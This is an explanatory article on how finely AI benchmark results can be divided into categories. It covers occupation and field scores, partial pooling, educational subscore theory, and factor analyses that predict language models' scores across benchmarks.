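*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. For 220 of the tasks, experts compared unlabelled work by models and a professional. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of cases. In some occupations every model did badly, while in others several came close to the professionals, which suggests that the same occupations are difficult for different models.

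The 220 tasks include only five per occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues collected three attempts per model on each task and had three experts grade every attempt, but an occupation's score still depends on which five tasks represent it.

Their clearest evidence of model-specific variation comes from dividing the tasks by file type instead. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on every file type except plain text, where GPT-5 led. Claude's higher overall performance can't explain why it trailed on plain text. The experts also tended to prefer Claude's formatting and GPT-5's accuracy. An employer who knows only a task's occupation would miss this difference. However, plain-text tasks also come from different occupations than tasks with spreadsheets or slides, so file type may not fully explain the difference.

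The overall figures are old. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) already discussed a win rate of 70.9% in December 2025. Newer leaderboards, such as Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, rank models by an overall rating, which doesn't show a model's strengths by occupation. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks covering 36 more occupations, but about two tasks per occupation are too few for separate scores.

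*ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) tested more recent models on professional knowledge instead of finished work. It gave 15 models 480 questions covering 116 occupations, written from the publications of regulators, licensing bodies and professional associations. The leading models scored 78–80% on questions for healthcare practitioners, 44–46% for installation, maintenance and repair, and 36–43% for office and administrative support. Within each group, these models' scores differ by at most 7 points, while scores for the highest and lowest of these groups differ by about 40. So for these models, most of the spread between broad groups comes from some groups' questions being harder for all of them.

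The results for single occupations are more striking and less reliable. GPT-5.4 got 60.3% overall but 0% for actuaries, sheet metal workers, and fish and game wardens. With 480 questions for 116 occupations, there are about four for each. If all questions were equally hard, a model that knows 60% of the answers would still miss all four with a probability of 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. Across 116 occupations, that makes about three scores of zero by luck alone. (This assumes that the model mostly gives the same answer when asked again, as Krishnan and colleagues asked each question three times.)

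If other models also do badly on the same four questions, the occupation may be hard for all of them, or the questions may happen to be harder than the rest of the work, and four questions are too few to tell which. For example, one question for flight attendants is about boarding pay under the union agreement of a single airline, GoJet. Models without web search did very poorly on it, but that is little evidence of how they would do on the rest of a flight attendant's work.

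Krishnan and colleagues also point out that GPT-5.4 answered every question for financial managers correctly, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo got none right. The two models' overall scores differ by 27 points, which accounts for 27 points of this 100-point gap. The other 73 are model-specific variation or noise, and there are too few questions to tell which.

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) averages each occupation's scores over three models, for example 0.97 for operations research analysts and 0.84 for office technicians. These averages can suggest which work is hard for current models, but they don't show each model's strengths.

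### Scientific creativity

*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) looked for uneven strengths in a more open-ended task. The study asked 30 versions of 19 models to propose ideas in response to 155 scientific questions, such as how to detect a new force of nature. A model kept adding ideas until one was incoherent or too similar to an earlier one, and its score was the number of ideas it produced.

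The strongest models did best in different fields. Gemini 2.5 Pro was strong in condensed matter physics and weaker in nanoscience, while a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best in neuroscience and worse in fundamental physics. All models answered the same questions, so these differences suggest that a model's overall level and the shared difficulty of each field don't fully explain its scores.

It is unclear how much of this is noise. The questions cover nine fields, counting four kinds of physics separately, with about 17 questions per field. The strongest models produced very many ideas on some questions and few on others, so a couple of questions that drew unusually many ideas could raise the average for a whole field. Mathur and colleagues do not report repeated runs that would show how stable the peaks are.

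They also sent each question to the model with the best score in its field, and found that this combination matched or beat the best single model in every field. But they chose these models by their scores on the same questions, so the combination couldn't score lower than a single model in any field, even if the differences between models were all luck. A better test would choose the models on half of the questions and compare scores on the other half.

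Mathur and colleagues conclude that stronger models perform less evenly, because the number of ideas they produce varies more from question to question. Part of this difference may come from the scale of the counts. If one model produced three times as many ideas as another on every question, its spread would be three times as large, but the two models' relative strengths across questions would be the same.

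### Rewording, renumbering and translation

A model's score can also vary between versions of the same problem. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has fixed wording and numbers that models may have seen in training. GSM-Symbolic, a 2025 benchmark, turned these problems into templates in which the names, objects and numbers can be changed. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the names and numbers significantly lowered scores. The solution steps stay the same, so part of the original score probably came from familiarity with the original text, although new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder.

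Enevoldsen and colleagues translated 100 such templates into 15 languages and generated 20 versions of each, for a total of 30,000 problems. The problems match across languages, so harder mathematics in one language can't explain a difference in performance. They then used odds instead of percentages to separate the effect of each combination of model and language from the effects of the problem, the language and the model.

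The amount of web text in a language, its grammatical distance from English, and features of the models such as their size accounted for 92% of the variation between languages, but only 23% of the variation specific to a model and a language. Even so, Enevoldsen and colleagues could predict a model's score in a language they had left out to within 6.0 percentage points, or 4.2 points after adding results from ten templates in that language. So for an untested category, knowing what makes it hard for models in general gives a good first forecast, and a small test improves it.

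Krishnan and colleagues removed the answer options from their questions. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 62.4% to 53.1%, GPT-5.4 from 60.3% to 54.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 58.7% to 50.6%. The average loss of 7.8 points is the shared effect of having to produce an answer instead of recognising it. GPT-5.4 lost 1.7 points less than average and Opus 1.5 points more, enough to swap the first two places. With 480 questions, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

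Patwardhan and colleagues also shortened their instructions to 42% of the original length, which left GPT-5 to work out more of the context, and it did worse. They report this experiment only for GPT-5, so we can't tell whether other models struggle as much with vague instructions.

If several wordings ask for the same thing, evaluators can treat the choice of wording as another source of noise and average over it, as *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) proposes. But small changes sometimes alter the question. One of the templates asked how much more likely one dice result was than another, which people could answer with a ratio or a difference, so Enevoldsen and colleagues added "expressed as percentage points". A higher score after that correction would show that the old question was unclear, but would be poor evidence that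 models are sensitive to wording.

### The same problem in testing people

Educational researchers have long separated scores in this way. They call model-specific variation the person-by-task interaction, meaning that some people do better on one task than their general level and the task's difficulty would predict. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) calls it the most important finding about performance assessments, which ask people to carry out practical tasks. It cites 1993 work by Shavelson and colleagues, who found that the interaction was large, so a student's score in a practical science assessment could depend heavily on which experiments the student happened to get.

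Medical educators call a similar pattern case specificity. A doctor who diagnoses one patient well may do poorly with the next, even when both cases seem to call for the same skill. The description "good at diagnosis" is therefore less useful for predicting how a doctor will do on the next case than it sounds.

The size of the interaction determines how well a test ranks people. Leaving out differences between graders, the reliability of a score based on *n* tasks is

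reliability = V(person) / (V(person) + V(person × task) / n)

where V(person) is the variance in people's general levels, and V(person × task) is the variance of the interaction, including noise. Suppose that the interaction is four times as large as the differences between people. One task gives a reliability of 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, and 16 tasks give 0.8. The difficulty of the tasks doesn't appear in the formula because a hard task lowers everybody's score and leaves the order unchanged. (How many items a subcategory needs is a separate calculation.)

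The same method gives mixed results for AI. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applied it to more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. By far the largest source of variation was that some benchmarks were harder than others for all models. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), by contrast, the interaction between model and benchmark made up about 58.8% of the random variation in the results of five models on four safety benchmarks. The estimated reliability of the models' overall ranking was 0.58, 0.37 and 0.00 in three alternative versions of the analysis, and zero could not be ruled out in any of them. Five models are too few for a precise estimate, but these results give little support for claiming that one of them is safer than another in general. A claim about a particular kind of safety test would be easier to defend.

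## Why not always use the narrowest categories?

Evaluators have only a sample of items, so dividing it into narrower categories leaves fewer items in each, and chance affects each score more. If evaluators knew a model's true success rate in every category, narrower categories would always give better forecasts. A short calculation shows roughly when the added error outweighs the benefit of narrower categories for one kind of prediction, a model's success rate on new items from a subcategory.

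### The break-even point

Suppose a model solves 70% of the items in a category with many subcategories. Its true success rates in the subcategories vary around 70% with a standard deviation of t. An evaluator can forecast its success rate in one subcategory from either of two scores.

- The category score ignores how far the subcategory lies from the category mean, so its average squared error is about t².
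- The subcategory's own score is off only because of luck. With n items and a success rate of p, its average squared error is p(1 − p)/n.

The subcategory's own score is the better forecast when

n > p(1 − p)/t²

| Spread between subcategories (t) | Break-even at p = 50% | At p = 70% | At p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 625 items | 525 items | 225 items |
| 5 points | 100 items | 84 items | 36 items |
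| 10 points | 25 items | 21 items | 9 items |

With 30 items in each subcategory, a success rate of 70% and a spread of 5 points, a subcategory's own score is typically off by 8.4 points and the category score by 5. The spread matters most, because halving it quadruples the number of items needed for the subcategory score to be as accurate as the category score.

The calculation treats the category score as exact, but that score contains some luck, which makes it a slightly worse forecast. The score also includes the subcategory's own items, which improves the forecast slightly. If the subcategories are equally large, these two effects cancel at the break-even point, so that point does not depend on the number of subcategories.

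To use the formula, evaluators have to estimate t. The spread of the observed scores overestimates it because that spread includes luck. For example, if subcategories of 30 items have a mean score of 70% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the observed variance is 100, and luck accounts for 70 of it (0.21/30, converted to squared percentage points). That leaves 30, so t is about 5.5 points, and the break-even point is about 70 items.

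MMLU's subjects have a median of 173 questions, well above the break-even point. For Qwen3 8B in Lin and colleagues' results, t is about 12 points, so the break-even point is about 13 questions. But much of that spread may come from differences in difficulty that models share. If the model-specific variation had a standard deviation of only 4 points, a subject's own score would need about 113 questions to improve on a forecast that already allowed for shared difficulty.

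The occupations in ORQA have about four questions each. For a model that answers 60% correctly, luck alone gives an occupation's score a standard error of 24 points. The score would predict the model's performance in that occupation better than its overall average only if its true success rates across occupations had a standard deviation above 24 points.

Choosing between two models in a subcategory can take more items than predicting one model's score, because luck affects both models' scores. The coarse forecast is now the overall gap between the models, and t is the spread of the true subcategory gaps around it. With a spread of 5 points, success rates near 70% and unrelated errors, the break-even point doubles from 84 items to 168. Models often fail on the same questions, so some of the luck cancels out and the break-even point is lower.

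### Combining the two scores

An evaluator doesn't have to choose between the two scores. Partial pooling takes a weighted average:

forecast = w × subcategory score + (1 − w) × category score

w = t² / (t² + p(1 − p)/n)

The weight w approaches 1 when the subcategory has many items or the subcategories differ widely, and 0 when the subcategory has few items or the subcategories have little real difference between them. This table shows the typical errors for a success rate of 70% and a spread of 5 points.

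| Items in the subcategory | Weight on its own score | Error of its own score | Error of category score | Error of pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 84 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 336 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.2 |

At the break-even point of 84 items, each score has a squared error of t², and the pooled forecast has half that, t²/2. The typical error falls from 5 percentage points to 3.5. Pooling helps most here because the two scores are equally accurate and their errors have different causes.

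Pooling gives a more plausible forecast for GPT-5.4, which scored 60.3% on ORQA but 0% on about four questions for actuaries. If occupations really differ by about 15 points, the score for actuaries gets a weight of 0.27, and the forecast is 44%. (The calculation of luck has to use the overall success rate. With p = 0, the formula would give no luck at all and treat the zero as certain.)

The reference class problem remains, because someone has to choose the wider category. Model B solved 15 of 20 algebra word problems, 90% of all algebra items and 65% of all word problems. With a spread of 10 points, the forecast for a question like Maya's notebooks is about 82% when pooled with algebra and about 70% when pooled with word problems. The choice of category still changes the forecast, but by 12 points instead of 25.

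Pooling reduces the average error over many subcategories but can increase it in an unusual one. Suppose the model's true success rate is close to 70% in most subcategories but 40% in one of them. If the model scores 40% on 21 items from that subcategory, and the spread across subcategories is 5 points, the pooled forecast is 64%. Someone looking for rare, serious weaknesses should therefore look at the unpooled score too, and test more items where it is low.

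### HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) applies partial pooling to AI evaluations with several levels. The software, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, groups repeated attempts by item, items by subdomain, and subdomains by domain. It estimates all levels together on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of successes over failures, and gives a range of plausible values for each estimate. As a result, a low score on one reasoning benchmark lowers the estimate for another.

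An example in HiBayES shows that a category score can depend on how many items each part has. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items. The plain average over all items is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. HiBayES puts overall performance about midway between the two domain scores. A user who mainly wants help with coding would do better with the coding score than with either overall figure.

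In another example, the software compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks. Both the software and ordinary statistical tests found clear differences on DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. This agreement is unsurprising because DS-1000 has 1,000 items and BoolQ has 3,270. With 1,000 items and a spread of 10 points, a subcategory's own score gets about 98% of the weight.

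Luettgau and colleagues recommend their approach especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where pooling matters more. But with so little data, the result depends heavily on the prior, which is the analyst's assumption about what values are plausible before seeing any results. In the comparison of Claude and GPT-4o, the prior for the spread between subdomains puts 95% of its weight below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, or about 4 percentage points near a success rate of 70%. A large dataset can outweigh this assumption, but an evaluator who used the same prior with 15 items per subdomain would more or less be assuming that the subdomains hardly differ.

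None of their worked examples tests whether pooled estimates better predict held-out results. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) makes a similar comparison for repeated attempts at the same tasks. Its statistical model combines information across tasks, and its estimates from five attempts per task closely matched a reference based on 80. This is good evidence that pooling can reduce the number of repeated runs needed, but it does not show how well a subcategory's pooled score predicts performance on new tasks in that subcategory.

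### The questions on the test and the questions outside it

Milletarì and Kundu distinguish between a benchmark's own tasks and the wider population of tasks. Narrow categories have a statistical disadvantage when someone uses the score to predict results on other tasks, but little or none when the claim is only about the benchmark's own tasks.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses "benchmark accuracy" for a model's average on the benchmark's own items and "generalized accuracy" for its average on the wider population of items. The report, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-3, tests its methods on 22 models and three benchmarks.

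The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the item scores divided by √n, is valid for generalized accuracy (accuracy on the wider population of items) but too large for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the fixed set of items in the benchmark). Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population, according to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication. This matters more in narrow categories because they contain fewer items.

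Repeated attempts help more when the model's answers to the same item are less consistent. For a success rate of 70%, the variance p(1 − p) is 0.21. Suppose that 0.15 of this comes from differences between items and 0.06 from inconsistent answers to the same item. Ten attempts per item reduce the second part to 0.006, for a total of 0.156. With a spread of 5 points between subcategories, the break-even point then falls by about a quarter, from 84 items to 62.

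The saving is even smaller if models are very consistent. Luettgau and colleagues ran several models about ten times on each of the 165 tasks in GAIA, a test of tool-using assistants, and found that on most tasks the models either always succeeded or always failed. More attempts at those tasks would reveal almost nothing about other tasks.

Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models to separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In BIG-Bench Hard, the AI models tested averaged roughly 83% both on "Penguins in a Table", which asks questions about small tables, and on "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. Results varied more between questions in "Penguins in a Table", while repeated answers to the same question were less consistent in "Formal Fallacies". Dividing the table questions more finely is therefore more promising,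 because some feature of the questions may explain which ones models fail. If a model passes and fails the same question on different attempts, no finer label for that question will predict the result of a single attempt.

These statistical models also give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages do, if their assumptions hold. Both methods assume that the benchmark's items resemble the new ones. An evaluator who tests 500 algebra problems from one textbook may get a narrow interval for problems like the textbook's, but a poor forecast for the equations an engineer solves.

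### When should a test report a subscore?

Bean and colleagues found that most AI benchmarks publish scores for subsets of their items. Many school and licensing tests do the same, and in educational testing these scores are called subscores. In *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, Haberman (2008) proposed that an observed subscore is worth reporting if it predicts a person's true subscore better than the total score does. The true subscore is the average the person would get over many equivalent sets of items.

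*An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) uses as an example an American test for future primary-school teachers, with 30 questions in each of four subjects. An imaginary candidate scores 12 in mathematics, where the average is 19.4, and 75 on the whole test, where the average is 78.6. There are two ways to estimate her true mathematics subscore.

- From her subscore: 19.4 + 0.85 × (12 − 19.4) = 13.1
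- From her total score: 19.4 + 0.31 × (75 − 78.6) = 18.3

The 0.85 is the reliability of the mathematics subscore, the share of the differences between candidates' scores that isn't due to luck. The 0.31 depends on how closely total scores track true mathematics subscores. Haberman's test compares how much each estimate reduces squared error relative to giving everyone the average score of 19.4. A reduction of 1 would mean a perfect estimate.

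| Subject | From the subscore | From the total score | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and language | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Mathematics is the only subject whose own score predicts how a candidate would do on another set of questions in that subject better than the total score does. The estimate in the last column combines the two scores, much like partial pooling, and is the most accurate in every subject. For the imaginary candidate, the combined estimate is 14.4.

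Sinharay and colleagues also divided the mathematics and science questions into three roughly equivalent short tests, each with ten questions per subject. Science scores on one short test correlated 0.42 with science scores on another, but 0.50 with that other test's total for both subjects. On one short test, 384 candidates scored 8 in mathematics and 4 in science. On each of the other two, only 68% of them scored higher in mathematics than in science. Among 373 candidates with the opposite pattern, 5 in mathematics and 7 in science, about half scored higher in science on another short test. Mathematics scores averaged 0.8 points higher than science scores, which partly explains the difference between the groups. A teacher who assigned extra lessons based on ten questions per subject would often choose the wrong subject.

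Most subscores on real tests don't have added value. Sinharay and colleagues report that a survey of 25 tests found 16 with no subscore that had added value, and nine where only some did. The survey appears in *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?* (Sinharay, 2010), along with simulations of many tests. In the simulations, a subscore generally needed about 20 items and a correlation with other subscores below about 0.85, after correcting for measurement error, to have added value.

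Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, summarise another set of simulations in one line:

value = 1.15 + 0.51 × reliability − 0.67 × correlation

Here the correlation is between the subscore and the rest of the test, again corrected for luck, and a value above 1 means that the subscore is worth reporting. A subscore with a reliability of 0.8 is worth reporting if the correlation is below about 0.83, and one with a reliability of 0.5 if the correlation is below 0.60. On an exam for doctors in training, one subscore was fairly precise, with a reliability of 0.73, but its value was only 0.87 because the rest of the exam already measured almost the same thing (the correlation was 0.97).

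Haberman's test is stricter than comparing a subcategory score with a plain category average. The estimate from the total score already accounts for shared difficulty because it starts from the average result in mathematics, so the subscore can add information only about the candidate's own strengths. The equivalent for AI is model-specific variation. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) doubt that the domain scores of Humanity's Last Exam support claims about distinct capabilities.

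As with the correlations between MMLU subjects, the result of Haberman's test also depends on which models are included. A subscore that fails among a mix of very weak and very strong models might pass among leading models with similar totals. But there are few such models, and the test must estimate reliability and correlation from their results. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that the original method does not account for sampling variability, which is a minor problem with several thousand candidates but a serious one with ten or twenty models. Sinharay (2019) adds significance tests to the method in *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing*.

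### An experiment with two, four and eight categories

Fensore, Dhole and colleagues (2026) varied how finely they divided questions in *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?*. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for relevant documents and a language model then answers from them. Their framework, HieraRAG, divides questions by complexity, by the type of answer, and by how far the question's wording differs from the document's. Each division has versions with two, four and eight categories.

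Fensore and colleagues had a language model write 5,872 questions about web pages, including 3,272 for comparing granularities. One system, which combined a standard keyword search with the model Falcon-3-10B, answered all of them. Another model scored each answer by how similar its meaning was to that of a reference answer, with 1 for the same meaning. The researchers define discriminative power as the standard deviation of the categories' average scores, and consider the granularity with the highest discriminative power the best.

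By this measure, complexity works best with eight categories (0.053), and answer type and wording work best with four (0.044 and 0.047). Fensore and colleagues conclude that the right number of categories depends on the kind of division, and that dividing answer type and wording more finely adds noise.

Discriminative power is a flawed measure of granularity because luck increases it. If each category had only one question, it would equal the standard deviation of single-question scores, which is probably several times higher than any of these figures. The categories would look extremely informative, even though each category's score would come from a single answer.

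To estimate how much of the reported spread could be luck, we need the standard deviation of single scores. Fensore and colleagues do not report it, but 0.2 is a reasonable assumption. *Evaluating Hybrid Retrieval Augmented Generation using Dynamic Test Sets* (Fensore, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment with the same model and measure. The average score was 0.668 when the system declined to answer 17% of the questions, and 0.771 with instructions under which it never declined. If refusals explain the difference, refusals scored about 0.17 on average and other answers about 0.77. That gap alone would give single scores a standard deviation of 0.23. Average scores in the newer experiment were around 0.70, which suggests somewhat fewer refusals and therefore a slightly smaller standard deviation.

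The spread expected from chance is 0.2 divided by the square root of the number of questions per category. Subtracting the square of this chance spread from the square of the reported spread, then taking the square root, gives an estimate of the real spread.

| Division | Categories | Questions in each (average) | Reported spread | Spread from luck | Estimated real spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
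| Complexity | 2 | 167 | 0.007 | 0.015 | none |
| | 4 | 83 | 0.035 | 0.022 | 0.027 |
| | 8 | 56 | 0.053 | 0.027 | 0.046 |
| Answer type | 2 | 167 | 0.024 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| | 4 | 83 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 0.038 |
| | 8 | 48 | 0.037 | 0.029 | 0.023 |
| Wording | 2 | 167 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.036 |
| | 4 | 83 | 0.047 | 0.022 | 0.042 |
| | 8 | 56 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 0.016 |

The eight complexity categories seem to differ. If they didn't, chance would produce a spread of 0.053 or more in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. Questions asking for a comparison of concepts averaged 0.766, while those asking for a short passage from the document averaged 0.619. For the eight wording categories, chance would produce a spread as large as the one reported in roughly a fifth of experiments, and for the eight answer types in about a tenth. These conclusions depend on the assumed 0.2. At 0.15, the spreads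 for all three divisions would be too large to attribute to chance, and at 0.25 only the spread for complexity would be.

The evidence for a best number of categories is weaker. Each change from four categories to eight, whether up or down, is no larger than about one standard error. The decline for answer type and wording is also odd. If each category is split into equal halves, the real variance between the halves is the variance between the original categories plus whatever variance the split reveals. It can't go down. (One common formula for the standard deviation could produce a fall of up to 7%, but the reported falls are 16% and 33%.)

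Luck or the study's design may explain the decline. Fensore and colleagues generated new questions at each level instead of dividing the same ones more finely. Their measure of how well a split works, the coherence ratio, gives some evidence that the questions changed. It divides the standard deviation between the new subcategories by the difference between their average score and the original category's score. If the same questions had simply been split into equal halves, that difference would be zero. For one of the wording categories, the difference was 0.086, about three times what luck would typically produce with a spread of 0.2 between questions.

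Fensore and colleagues consider a coherence ratio above 2 good and one below 1 poor. Complexity, the division with the highest discriminative power, had a poor average ratio of 0.40, while answer type averaged 1.44. But the ratio is very noisy. With this many questions, roughly a quarter of the ratios would exceed 2 by chance even if the categories did not really differ, whatever the standard deviation of single scores. The best split for answer type had a ratio of 3.31, which is unremarkable among 18 splits.

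People also found the fine categories hard to apply. When two annotators assigned 60 questions to the narrowest categories, their agreement was 28.6%. Fensore and colleagues compare this with 12.5% for random choices among eight categories. However, the 28.6% also includes matches at the next level up, which has only four categories, so random choices would match 25% of the time. Even a precise score in a narrow category is of little use for a forecast if the user can't tell which new questions belong in that category.

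These results come from one system, so they can't separate difficulty shared across models from model-specific variation. The gap between categories may also differ between similar systems. In the 2025 experiment, questions worded like the document scored an average of 0.20 higher than questions worded differently. In the newer experiment, which used the same language model but a simpler search method and new questions, the gap was 0.08.

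## Do scores in different categories rise and fall together?

If the models that do well in one category almost always do well in the others, separate category scores add little to an overall score. Feinberg and Wainer found that on educational tests, a subscore adds less the more closely it correlates with the rest of the test. Several research groups have looked for such correlations in tables of language models' benchmark scores. Most of their evidence concerns which of two models does better, but some concerns a model's score on a benchmark it has not been tested on.

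### Components and factors

Suppose that four models take two tests of mathematics and two of coding.

| | Algebra | Geometry | Python | Debugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 78 | 68 | 82 | 57 |
| Model F | 62 | 52 | 78 | 53 |
| Model G | 52 | 42 | 68 | 43 |
| Model H | 48 | 38 | 52 | 27 |
| Average | 60 | 50 | 70 | 45 |

Principal component analysis first subtracts each test's average, which removes the effect of the test's difficulty common to all the models. Model E is then at +18, +18, +12 and +12. The analysis then finds the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of the variance between models as possible. Here the best weights are equal, and they put the four models at +15, +5, −5 and −15. This first component is each model's overall level, and it accounts for 93% of the variance. The other 7% belongs to a second component, mathematics minus coding, which is a pattern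 in the model-specific variation. E and H are 3 points better in mathematics and 3 points worse in coding than their overall levels imply, and F and G are the other way round.

Two known scores are now enough to forecast the rest of a model's row. A new model that scores 66 in algebra and 80 in Python is 6 points above average in mathematics and 10 above average in coding, so the natural forecasts are 56 in geometry and 55 in debugging.

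Factor analysis has much the same aim, but it also includes a separate term for each test, which covers luck and quirks such as an unusual answer format. A model's score on a test is the sum of its factor values, each multiplied by the test's "loading" on that factor, plus the test's separate term. To decide how many factors to keep, researchers often compare them with factors from random tables of the same size.

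Neither method determines what a factor represents. Model E's scores can be described as +15 overall with a lean of 3 points towards mathematics, or as +18 in mathematics and +12 in coding, and both descriptions fit the table exactly. Researchers choose between such descriptions and then name the factors after the tests that load most heavily on them.

Even when the first component explains 93% of the variance, the gap between two models can vary across categories enough to matter to a buyer. E beats F by 16 points in algebra but by only 4 in Python.

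### One factor or several?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a single general factor to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component of people's test scores typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance.

Burnell and colleagues (2023) applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 language models on 27 HELM tasks and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found one dominant factor. Later papers give different estimates of how much of the variance this factor explains. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, estimate 85%, and Krakauer estimates about 66%.

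*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a single factor in newer data, the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Comparison with random tables supported keeping only this factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and all ten benchmarks loaded heavily on it.

The research organisation Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for two in different categories. (The write-up gives both 15 and 17 as the number of benchmarks, and in one place swaps the two medians.) If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.79 means that two benchmarks put a random pair of models in the same order about 80% of the time, and 0.68 means about 75%. A coding benchmark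 is therefore only slightly better than a mathematics benchmark at predicting which of two models will score higher on another coding benchmark, and neither is very reliable on its own.

Because of these correlations, Epoch publishes a single number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which adapted it from item response theory. Each model gets one capability value, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. The predicted score is 50% when capability equals difficulty, and it rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases. All the values lie on one scale, so the method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Ho and colleagues fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. For benchmarks with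 more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variance on average.

They also tested whether the index could predict a measure outside the table, the "time horizon", which is how long people need for the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. An average over many categories can therefore predict a new kind of task better than a typical narrow test does, at least across models that differ widely in capability.

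The index's prediction errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal components to look for such patterns. The first component has positive weights on all the main benchmarks and captures about half of the variance. The second, barely larger than chance would produce, contrasts agentic tasks with vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. So knowing who made a model, as well as its overall level, can improve a forecast of its performance on agentic tasks.

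### Predicting missing scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos used these regularities to build BenchPress, a program that estimates scores nobody has measured. They collected published results up to May 2026 and kept a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the cells filled. BenchPress fills in the rest in four steps.

1. It converts each percentage to log-odds.
2. It rescales each benchmark so that the models' average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1.
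3. It fits a formula to the known scores.
4. It applies the formula to the empty cells and reverses the first two steps.

The formula for a model *m* and a benchmark *b* is

predicted score = overall average + offset of *m* + offset of *b* + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The offsets measure how far the model and the benchmark each lie from the overall average. The two products correspond to the lean towards mathematics or coding in the small table. The *u* values belong to the model and the *v* values to the benchmark. BenchPress starts from random values, finds the best *u* values while holding the *v* values fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats both steps. A penalty keeps the values small, so that a model with few scores doesn't get an extreme profile.

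Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two factors because a simpler version of their method predicted hidden scores most accurately with two. One factor tracks general capability. The other contrasts coding and long documents with web research and competition mathematics. Claude models are near one end of this second factor, as in Epoch's analysis, but here several agent tasks are at the opposite end. The two studies agree more on which models stand out than on what the second dimension measures.

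To test the program, they hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the table. The median error was 4.6 percentage points. They also gave GPT-5.5 the results of five similar models and asked it for the missing score. Its median error was 4.7 points when the names of models and benchmarks were hidden and 3.5 when it could see them. The names may have helped it recall published results.

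Some of the error comes from the published scores in the table, which were obtained with different prompts, settings and amounts of reasoning. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that changing the testing software can shift a score by more than 5 points. No set of factors could predict such shifts from the model and the benchmark alone.

They also looked for a short list of benchmarks from which to predict all the others. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the benchmark that reduced the error most. The first five were:

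- GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions
- Humanity's Last Exam
- the model's rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests
- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU
- ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles

With these five tests, the median error over the whole table was 3.9 points. With a set that was cheaper to run, made up of GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, a code-editing test and two mathematics tests, it was 4.55 points.

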